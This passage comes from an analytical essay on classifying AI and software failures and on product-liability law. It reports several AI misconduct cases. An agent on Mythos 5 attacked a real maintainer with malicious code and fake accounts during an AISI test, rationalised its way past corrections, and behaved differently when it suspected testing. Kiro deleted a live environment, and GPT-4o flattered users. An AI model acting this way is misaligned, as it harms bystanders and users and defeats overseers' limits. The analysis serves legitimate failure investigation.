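- Some depend on an unknown fact about the application. Another add-on could not retrieve folders whose names ended in a blank space, a case that its specification did not mention.
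- Some depend on an unknown fact about the environment. An add-on crashed under heavy load on one company's version of Java, which changed the order of some operations without documenting it.
- Some are lost among too many combinations. A tool for comparing files failed when one of them was a link to a file that somebody had moved. This kind was the most common.

The remaining 36 faults fell under "bad testing". In one of them, a version control tool reported a conflict between two identical files. Detecting conflicts was one of the tool's main purposes, so the developers should have tested such a basic case.

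Gazzola and colleagues classified a fault as bad testing whenever they could find no factor that made it hard to detect, so a more imaginative reader of the same reports might have counted fewer cases. They consider 70% a cautious figure for the share of faults with such a factor, because incomplete reports may have hidden some factors. But another of their rules could have raised the figure. When they did not have the specification, they assumed it did not cover inputs that had little to do with the function's purpose. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

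The 70% also depends on how well the developers tested, because users report only the faults that remain after testing. If these developers had caught half of the 36 badly tested faults before release, the field-intrinsic share would have risen to 82% (83 out of 101), even though the other faults were no harder to find. A high share can therefore be a sign of good testing, and it does not measure the proportion of failures that companies cannot prevent.

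Some of the individual judgements are open to dispute too. A program that tries random folder names, including odd ones, could find the blank-space fault with little effort. Faults involving products that appear after the release are also hard to classify. Chillarege and Bassin found that faults in working with other products peaked almost a year after release, probably as customers installed products that had not existed during testing. They attribute such faults to the design review, because reviewers are supposed to anticipate future products. But Gazzola and colleagues put a similar fault, involving the new Java feature, among those that testers could not have found.

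None of this software was AI, so the categories must be applied to AI with care. A model that takes photographs or free text has more possible inputs than anyone could test, so a company could blame almost any failure on the number of combinations. Gazzola and colleagues guard against this by counting a fault as field-intrinsic only if neither exhaustive nor selective testing would work. The face-matching model could be given endless different faces, but it is wrong on one woman in five, and testing it on a modest sample of women would reveal that. For AI, the share of realistic inputs that a fault affects matters more than the number of possible inputs.

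Cedar shows another problem with the criterion. Reasonable testing would have found the crease fault, and Cedar's testing did find it, so a yes to the question does not by itself show that the testing was bad. An investigator also has to ask what the test found and what people did with the result.

### Structural and incidental blindness

Bajaj seems to draw the same distinction, dividing unnoticed failures into incidental ones, which an available but unused measurement would have revealed, and structural ones, which no available measurement would have revealed. A company can catch incidental failures by adding a known check, but it needs a new kind of measurement to catch structural ones.

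Bajaj's distinction, unlike that of Gazzola and colleagues, ignores how much effort testing takes. A check counts as available even if running it on every combination would take centuries. The fault with the moved file could be incidental for Bajaj, because a comparison with the right answer would reveal it. It could still be field-intrinsic for Gazzola and colleagues, because testers would have been unlikely to try that combination. Neither of Bajaj's terms fits Ash, which used the right measurement but was unlucky.

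Bajaj classes the wrongly averaged ratio in the TRL training library as a case of structural blindness, although a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a public specification. By Bajaj's definition the blindness was incidental, unless only the usual loss curves, rewards and benchmark scores count as available checks. But then any failure those checks missed would be structural, and the distinction between structural and incidental blindness would be of little use.

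Reward models raise the same difficulty. Bajaj treats human judgements of a model's answers as a measurement that ordinary training systems cannot supply, but notes that companies often skip these judgements or collect them only at the end. A company that could pay people to read the answers but decides not to has made a financial choice, so it seems more like Birch than like a company with a fault it could not detect.

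### Hindsight and cost

A fault usually looks easy to find once people know about it. For 70 of the field-intrinsic failures, Gazzola and colleagues could tell how many user actions it took to reproduce each one, and 54 took three or fewer. Anybody can create a folder with a space at the end of its name, but the hard part was thinking of that among all the other things to try.

Hindsight also distorts calculations of cost. Suppose it costs £2 to check a scan by hand. A test of Ash's size would have cost Birch £2,900 more and lowered its chance of missing the crease fault from 90% to 5%. Once we know the fault exists, the larger test is worth the money if the fault would do more than about £3,400 of harm (£2,900 divided by 0.855). One tenfold overdose could easily do more than that. But Birch did not know before the test that the fault existed. If it had reason to think that one model in ten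 has a fault of this kind, the break-even point was about £34,000 of harm. The larger test may well have been worth buying even so, but its expected benefit was a tenth of what it appears to be after the overdose.

Showing with 95% confidence that a model errs no more than once in a million scans takes about 3 million correct readings in a row, which would cost £6 million at £2 each. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. They say people must also understand how critical systems work, which they think is not currently feasible for AI, so they recommend surrounding AI with simpler safeguards. A company can miss a one-in-a-million fault without having tested badly, but it has tested badly if it cites 1,500 correct readings as proof that its model never errs. That would be true even of Ash, whose test supported only the claim that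 the model is wrong on no more than about one scan in 500.

One way to avoid hindsight bias is to judge people by what they knew at the time. The Hubble case is strong because people could have seen then that the test results disagreed. A second null corrector had revealed the mistake, but technicians overruled its result. The chairman of the investigation counted at least three occasions in 1982 when people missed clear evidence of a problem (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Leveson defends the operators at Moerdijk on the same principle. They turned up the heat when the reactor was already too hot, which looks reckless now, but nobody had trained them to start the plant, and they expected alarms during a restart.

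It remains unclear who should decide what is reasonable. Courts have their own standards of care. In the bug study, the researchers decided. Two of them read the reports independently, and then the whole group settled the disagreements. At Moerdijk the company largely decided, because Dutch regulators relied on operators to find their own shortcomings and mainly checked that the right written procedures existed. A company that sets its own standard can set it so low that nearly any test counts as reasonable.

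The Ariane project offers a better standard, because its engineers had written one down before the accident. They originally planned to include the real measuring units in simulations of the whole flight, using the cheaper of two methods. In 1992 the project decided to use software stand-ins instead. The Board accepted that the reasons were technically valid, but thought that a less accurate simulation with the real units would have been better. Its criticism is fairer than most judgements made after an accident, because the project had once planned the kind of test that the Board found missing.

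## Language model failures of 2025 and 2026 that testing missed

AI companies rarely publish their test plans, so outsiders can seldom judge a company against its own plan, as the Ariane inquiry did. Since 2025, however, several developers have explained after a failure what they had tested and why it was not enough. The evidence is mostly the developers' own accounts, and a developer may have reasons to prefer one label for its failure over another.

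### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that deliver the model to users.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to the way servers shared the work then increased the proportion, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. In the second fault, a wrong setting on one type of server occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever belonged in the answer, so the reply to a question in English might contain a Thai word.

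The third fault, which had a longer history, affected how the software chooses the next token. The software discards the least probable candidates and picks at random from the rest. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that it sometimes discarded the most probable one, and they added a patch. This happened because different steps of the calculation used different number formats. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4004. A 32-bit format distinguishes them, but the 16-bit format that Claude used rounds both to about 0.4004, so two steps can rank the tokens differently.

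In late August 2025 Anthropic's engineers deployed a proper fix and removed the patch, which they thought they no longer needed. But the patch had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The approximation was supposed to affect only the least probable candidates, but for some combinations of settings it returned completely wrong results.

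Before such changes, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and released the change to a small group first. Anthropic says these checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model gets 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions right normally, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, far less than the 1.3 or so by which it typically varies by chance. If 16% are affected, the expected score falls by 3.2 points, which a careful tester might notice.

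Even then, the benchmark's requests would have to reach the model by the same route as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public, to catch errors like the routing error.

The 0.8% figure greatly understates the effect on users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong server. After that, their next messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others noticed none, which made the complaints look contradictory.

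Anthropic's label, "infrastructure bugs alone", describes where the faults were, and both implementation and design errors can occur in infrastructure. The first two bugs are clear implementation failures, since nobody planned to send short requests to the wrong servers or to put Thai words into English answers. The compiler fault is also an implementation failure, though Anthropic's engineers did not write the compiler. Removing the patch was a design error, much like leaving Ariane 5's variables unprotected, because the engineers did what they had planned and the plan rested on a mistaken belief.

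The testing was also inadequate, and Anthropic admits it should have identified the gaps earlier. The case for blaming the testing is strongest for the second fault, because a program can easily detect Thai characters in English answers, and Anthropic has added such a check. The case is weakest for the compiler fault, which came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

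### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a combination of training changes. Several reward signals rate the model's answers during part of training, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

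OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. Some simple arithmetic shows how this can go wrong. Let λ be the share of the total reward that comes from signals favouring agreeable answers:

$$R=(1-\lambda)\,r_{\text{main}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{agreeable}}$$

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the agreeable one, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher weighted average as long as λ, the weight on the agreeable signal, is below one third. If two changes each raise λ from 0 to 0.2 when tested alone, the candid answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With both changes, λ is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

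OpenAI's tests of the finished update gave conflicting results:

- The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said that it felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

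OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and the user trial overrule the experts. That seems right, and there was a specific reason to distrust the user trial, which relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on their ratings produces a model that flatters, and that model then scores well in a trial based on their ratings. More users would have made the result more precise without removing this bias.

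Willison calls GPT-4o's flattery a "sycophancy bug", but no code is known to have departed from its design. Training raised the reward OpenAI had chosen, and that reward was wrong for the purpose, so this is a design failure. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which also places the fault in the design. "Robustness failure" fits poorly because the people in the trial were ordinary users who probably received the same flattery as everyone else.

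The update failed verification as well as validation. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had no test that could block a release for sycophancy, and began to add one after it withdrew the update.

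The experts' warning was vague, so OpenAI was not quite in the same position as Cedar, the made-up company that found a fault in its model and sold the model anyway. But the warning was a result of the testing, and a company that pays experts to notice what its measurements miss should expect them to disagree with the measurements sometimes.

### Kiro and the 13-hour outage

Amazon and its critics disagree about what to call the December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, though they agree on much of what happened.

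The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's claim that Kiro's solution was to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

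Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage.

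Gizmodo answers that a person could have made the same error, but in this case an AI agent did. Both points are true. The outage required a role with too many permissions and a decision to use them destructively. Amazon's argument shows that the permissions were dangerous whoever held them, but not that Kiro's decision made no difference. Establishing that would require knowing how often an engineer with the same permissions and the same problem would have deleted the environment. If agents do this more often than people, the same permissions are more dangerous when an agent holds them.

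Amazon could have measured how often Kiro chose to delete something important by giving it similar problems and the same permissions in a copy of the environment. Amazon did not mention such a test in its statement, so the case is better evidence about how failures are labelled than about testing.

Whether this was a design or an implementation failure depends on a detail that published accounts report differently. "Misconfigured" implies that a correct configuration existed and somebody departed from it, which would be an implementation failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* supports this reading. It describes Kiro as inheriting an engineer's elevated access and bypassing the two-person sign-off required for such changes. But The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had operator-level permissions with no mandatory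 peer review, and that AWS introduced such safeguards only afterwards. If so, the company had planned to let agents work this way, and the failure was in the design. Amazon confirms that it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which fits the second account slightly better. Perhaps a sign-off rule existed for people's changes and nobody had extended it to an agent using a person's account, which would also be a design failure.

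Whether the mistake was "user error" also depends on what the system includes. If the system is Kiro alone, the permissions are outside it and the engineer who set them is a user. If the system also includes the permissions and the review of Kiro's work, then Amazon built all of it, and the same mistake is an engineering error. The second definition is more sensible for an agent, because an agent cannot do anything without permissions.

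### Mythos 5 in a British security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested AI agents with a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, targeted an unrelated software project on the public internet. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm.

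AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. Agents acted outside the scope of the exercise in ten of them: nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both the test and the models failed, and the later investigations make it possible to distinguish the two failures.

#### The setup

AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full abilities. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. These were design failures. There was also an implementation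 failure in a number of runs, where a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with AISI's test, where the access was intentional. The same danger therefore came from an implementation failure in Anthropic's case and a design decision in AISI's. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 records of test runs, missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of runs that turned out to have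 internet access.

#### The conduct

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated parts of the incident to find out how much the model contributed. They used simulated tools so that nothing could reach the real internet. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far, so they took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 corrections stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model carry on. Separately, they asked it whether carrying on would do harm.

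The table also includes Anthropic's replay of the incident. Kumari reports the results in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Anthropic's replay from one point in the incident | Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, three other models in 0% to 13% |
| 16 corrections in the summary | Mythos 5 | It continued the attack in all 25 runs |
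| 16 corrections and an explicit instruction not to attack | Mythos 5 | It continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| The model | AISI's set of 100 new simulated exercises | Mythos 5 carried an attack to its last stage in 60% of runs, seven other models in 0% to 32% |

The first and last rows are evidence that the setup wasn't the only cause, because other models behaved much better in the same setup. The middle rows are evidence that the setup mattered too. A plain instruction, which AISI had not given in July, stopped most of the attacks, though with only 25 runs the true rate of disobedience could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

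Mythos 5 had the relevant knowledge. After about four corrections, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking at the same rate. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the person was simulated. In 12% of its answers, for example, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, though Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let it continue.

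AISI (2026) calls this a failure of alignment, which it defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. That label is correct, but such a failure could be one of design or robustness, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer a hypothesis for each. Training may have rewarded reasoning that allowed the model to finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. This would be a design failure like OpenAI's, in which the reward favoured the wrong thing. Alternatively, the training in good behaviour may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. This would be a robustness failure, and also a design failure, since long tasks are a large part of what people use such agents for. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the causes is indirect, because they lack detailed information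 about how Anthropic trained the model.

The fault was not hard to find with a suitable exercise, but thinking of that exercise was difficult. If the fault appears in 60% of suitable exercises, five runs would miss it only about 1% of the time. AISI was measuring the models' capabilities, and it discovered how Mythos 5 would behave by accident, when its security team noticed unusual network traffic.

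It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has repaired the fault. Of two later models, Mythos 5.1 carried the attack to the last stage in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 0%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested than Mythos 5, which suspected this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

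Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, but that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to hacking exercises, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The first claim warrants some caution. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, a monitor that reviews records after the event would probably have missed the problem, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

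### When nobody can list the intended conditions

The label "robustness failure" is hard to apply to a general model because the model's intended conditions are hard to define. The makers of a face-matching model can write down whom the police will search for. OpenAI could not list ChatGPT's uses that way, since it had 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context" at the time of the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the intended conditions include anything a person might type, no use falls outside them, and every failure looks like bad design or bad testing. If they include only what the developer tested, every failure that the tests missed looks like a lack of robustness.

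The list of intended conditions can also become outdated. OpenAI reported that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. This change happened before the update, so a list that left out personal advice was already out of date, even if a defender of the company could call this a change in conditions.

The safety requirement introduced earlier had the form *A* ⇒ *G*, where *A* describes the conditions and *G* the guarantee. A developer who cannot write *A* can sometimes write a *G* that should hold under any conditions. One example is "Do not attack people who have nothing to do with the task", and we can tell that Mythos 5 broke this guarantee without listing the possible tasks. A list of forbidden targets would not have worked, because it could not name every stranger on the internet. In a few of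 its answers, Mythos 5 gave the maintainer's absence from the exercise's list of forbidden targets as a reason to think the account was a legitimate target.

The approach works less well for sycophancy. Encouragement that would suit a nervous student may harm someone about to stop taking medication, so the developer still has to specify the circumstances in the guarantee. The approach does not work at all for ordinary quality, such as how well a model translates a rare language, because the developer has to say which languages it means to support.

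Implementation failures are the easiest to label in a general model, because evaluators compare the faulty system with a working copy of the same model rather than with a list of uses. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search for the three bugs by limiting its engineers' access to users' conversations. But once the engineers had found the bugs, they could tell that the routing was wrong without knowing what anyone had asked.

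With agents, part of the list depends on whoever sets them up. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* examined 695 incidents and concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between human checks. Amazon both made Kiro and decided what it could access. When one company develops the model and another sets up the agent, the developer may never learn which permissions the model will have, and the customer may not know which ones the developer tested.

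A developer without a list of uses can still use past failures to choose tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records about AI agents, including 92 safety failures that no attacker triggered. It compares these records with a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents and finds that every test involves an attacker. OpenAI's safety tests had a similar gap in April 2025, because the ones that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No attacker was involved in the flattery, the misrouted requests, the deleted environment or the attack on the software project.

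## How product liability law draws the line

A court does not have to accept a company's label for its own failure, such as "user error" for Amazon's Kiro outage. A person who sues a manufacturer over an injury usually has to show that the product was legally defective. American law recognises three kinds of defect, while the European Union (EU) uses a single test for defectiveness.

The American categories come from the 1998 *Restatement* on product liability, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. According to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a law textbook, courts have widely adopted them:

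- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however much care the company took.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the lack of that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.
- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings could have done the same, and the lack of them makes the product not reasonably safe.

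A manufacturing defect is close to an implementation failure, and a design defect is close to a design failure. Poor robustness and bad testing have no category of their own, so a claimant has to fit them into one of the law's three defect categories.

The category determines what the claimant must prove. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), a man said the rear axle assembly of his new pickup truck had come apart and made him crash, while Ford said the crash had broken it. The jury awarded him $215,380 for a manufacturing defect. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial court had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's "specifications or planned output". Without that question, the jury might have based its verdict on a design defect, which under Texas law requires proof of a safer alternative design. The court added that a product's failure alone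 does not generally prove a defect.

### One overdose, three defects

The example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, the made-up companies that sell the same dose-reading model, shows what difference the category makes. The model drops the decimal point when a crease runs through the number, and a patient gets ten times the right dose and sues.

If the patient can prove a manufacturing defect, it doesn't matter how well the company tested the system. Ash, which tested 1,500 scans and was unlucky, is as liable as Birch, which tested 50. But a manufacturing defect is difficult to prove here, because all three companies downloaded the same file and sold it unchanged, so each copy is what the company meant to sell.

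To prove a design defect, the patient needs to show that there was a reasonable alternative design. An obvious one is a simple rule that rejects any dose far above the normal one, which would have stopped the overdose. Some misread doses were foreseeable, and the rule guards against them whatever their cause, so the patient has a good answer if Ash argues that nobody could foresee the trouble with creases. Testing matters here mainly as evidence of what the company could foresee. Cedar found the fault, so it can hardly deny that it foresaw the risk.

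A warning claim would also be easiest to bring against Cedar, because it knew about the creases and told nobody. Ash and Birch could only have warned hospitals that the model might misread some doses, and the patient would have to show that such a general warning would have changed what the staff did.

A claimant can also sue for negligence, which concerns the company's conduct rather than the product. Birch's 50 scans would be central to that claim.

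### A bug in every copy

Suppose instead that Birch wrote its own program. Birch intended it to copy the whole dose, but a programmer typed one wrong character, so every copy of the program drops some decimal points. It is disputed whether a mistake in every copy can be a manufacturing defect.

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, supports treating a programming error like a manufacturing defect. Car manufacturers would be strictly liable for malfunctions caused by programming errors, just as for those caused by broken hardware, even if they had taken care. The wording of the American rule allows this, because a program with a wrong character departs from its intended design and the rule does not require a comparison with other copies.

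But the *Restatement*'s commentary, which the Texas court quoted, describes a manufacturing defect as a "physical departure" from the intended design, and a typing mistake in source code is hardly physical. Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot malfunction, which also counts against calling the mistake a manufacturing defect, because they treat writing code as part of design. De Haas and Houkes reject that argument, but their objections do not settle which legal category a bug belongs in.

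The most workable answer is to call a bug a manufacturing defect only if the code departed from a definite plan. Birch's wrong character and the wrongly averaged ratio in the TRL training library would both qualify. A model that learned from its training data to drop decimal points would not, unless "the model reads every dose correctly" counts as its intended design. If it did, every wrong answer would be a manufacturing defect, and the Texas court's requirement of a specific departure would mean very little.

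For a typing mistake, the choice may not change the outcome much, because the corrected program is an obvious alternative design. The choice matters more for a learned model, where the claimant may need an expert to show that different data or a different objective would have prevented the harm.

### Testing as the legal standard

Geistfeld's proposal for automated cars, as summarized by NYU Law, distinguishes crashes that happen because the operating system malfunctions from those that happen although it works as designed. Strict liability would cover the malfunctions. For the other crashes, Geistfeld would ask whether testing before the car went on sale had shown that it drove safely enough.

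This suits automated cars better than it would suit human drivers. Cars with the same software drive in much the same way, so one car's record over many test miles is evidence about the whole fleet. Federal regulators would set the required performance, and a manufacturer that met it and warned buyers properly would generally have met its duty under state law. A manufacturer would be liable for negligence if it broke the regulations or did not give equal weight to the safety of its customers and of bystanders.

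Bad testing would then matter in itself, not just as evidence of another fault. A company that tested too little would lack the proof of safety that the law required, even if nobody could say which part of the software was wrong. Geistfeld argues that this would make liability predictable enough that it wouldn't hold back a technology that saves lives.

One of several objections is the number of test miles required. Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles and that regulators require half that rate, or one per 200 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need about three times that distance, or 600 million miles, without a death. That would take 100 cars about 23 years at an average of 30 miles an hour, day and night. Minor crashes are far more common, so a test could measure their rate in a reasonable time, but a car that has fewer minor crashes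 does not necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

An average can also hide poor results for one group, as it did in the face-matching test. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, five of them with pedestrians at night. An automated car that has 50 crashes over the same distance, ten of them with pedestrians at night, has halved the total but doubled the danger to those pedestrians. Geistfeld's rule about bystanders would help if the manufacturer had put its passengers first, but it is less clear that it would help if the car detected pedestrians poorly in the dark. The results also apply only to the version tested, so regulators would have to decide which software updates need a new test.

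The distinction between a malfunction and a system that works as designed is harder to make workable for learned software. If a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow has malfunctioned, strict liability covers most serious mistakes by such software, and the testing standard applies to few of them. If it has not, a manufacturer with good test results could escape liability for nearly all of them. Whether the car malfunctioned depends on what counts as a learned system's plan, and the same question makes design and implementation failures hard to separate.

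The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) favours strict liability for driverless crashes in general. The claimant would only have to prove that the wrong occurred and that the defendant was responsible. The association represents trial lawyers, who earn their living from such claims, but its proposal avoids the argument about malfunctions. It also places the cost of the remaining crashes on manufacturers, who can spread it across the price of their cars. Under Geistfeld's standard, by contrast, some victims of a well-tested car would have no product claim. The drawback of strict liability is that manufacturers would pay for crashes that no reasonable design could have avoided.

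### Tesla's Autopilot in court

A Florida case shows how American courts now handle these questions. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's limit for that road, and he reached down for a phone he had dropped. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

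The claimants alleged all three kinds of defect, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom threw out the manufacturing defect claim, Fortune (2025) reported, but let a jury decide the design and warning claims.

One alleged design defect was that drivers could switch Autopilot on outside the conditions it was meant for. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, its steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the car allowed it on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. Tesla argued that the driver should decide where to use it. The claimants pointed to an alternative design already on sale, Cadillac's Super Cruise, which drivers could use only on suitable roads. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*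 also explains another alleged defect, weak monitoring of drivers. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, but he could get it back by putting the car in park and then in drive.

An engineer could call this a robustness failure, or simply misuse, because the car was outside its intended conditions. But under one of Florida's tests, a product has a design defect if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. This test resembles ISO's treatment of foreseeable misuse, and it means that a manufacturer cannot avoid a design claim just by defining the intended conditions narrowly.

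The judge also had to decide which crash tests the jury could see. Tesla's expert had tested three other companies' cars to show that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash. In the first set of tests, the cars approached the rear of a target in their own lane, by day, at 25 miles an hour. McGee had hit the side of a parked car at night at about 60. The judge, in effect ruling on external validity, excluded those tests as too different from the crash but admitted two other sets, run at night at about McGee's speed with the target side-on. None of the tests could show whether Tesla had tested Autopilot properly before selling it, because they came after the crash and used other companies' cars.

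In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla was to pay about $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, despite Tesla's argument that the car was not defective and that McGee alone was to blame, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026). The victims' status as bystanders mattered a great deal. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have collected nothing, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

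### Are chatbots products?

With standalone software, American courts first have to decide whether it is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and inadequate warning go ahead. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge tied the claims to features of the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not to the ideas the chatbot expressed.

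Lawyers disagree about how much this decided. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* reports that the court treated the app as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The ruling only let the claims proceed, and the case settled before the court reached their merits, so it is weak authority for either view.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI faces several similar cases in California, and claimants may look for evidence of how long it tested its models and what it tested for. OpenAI has admitted that in April 2025 none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. That admission could help show an unreasonable design or negligence, but it would not prove that the missing test caused a particular death.

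### The single European test

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product and does not use the three American categories. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after release.

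The patient who received the overdose would therefore not have to choose between a design and a manufacturing defect. Ash, Birch and Cedar would probably all be liable, since people are entitled to expect a dose reader to read creased paper, or at least to reject a scan it cannot read. The companies could not blame whoever published the model. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states that a manufacturer can be liable for free software it builds into a commercial product, even if the software's non-commercial developer is not. A warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

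The directive makes proof easier as well. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations, though the company can try to rebut the presumption:

- The company does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
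- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last rule could matter most for AI. A patient would not have to explain how a model's weights turned 2.5 into 25, or even why AI makes such an explanation difficult.

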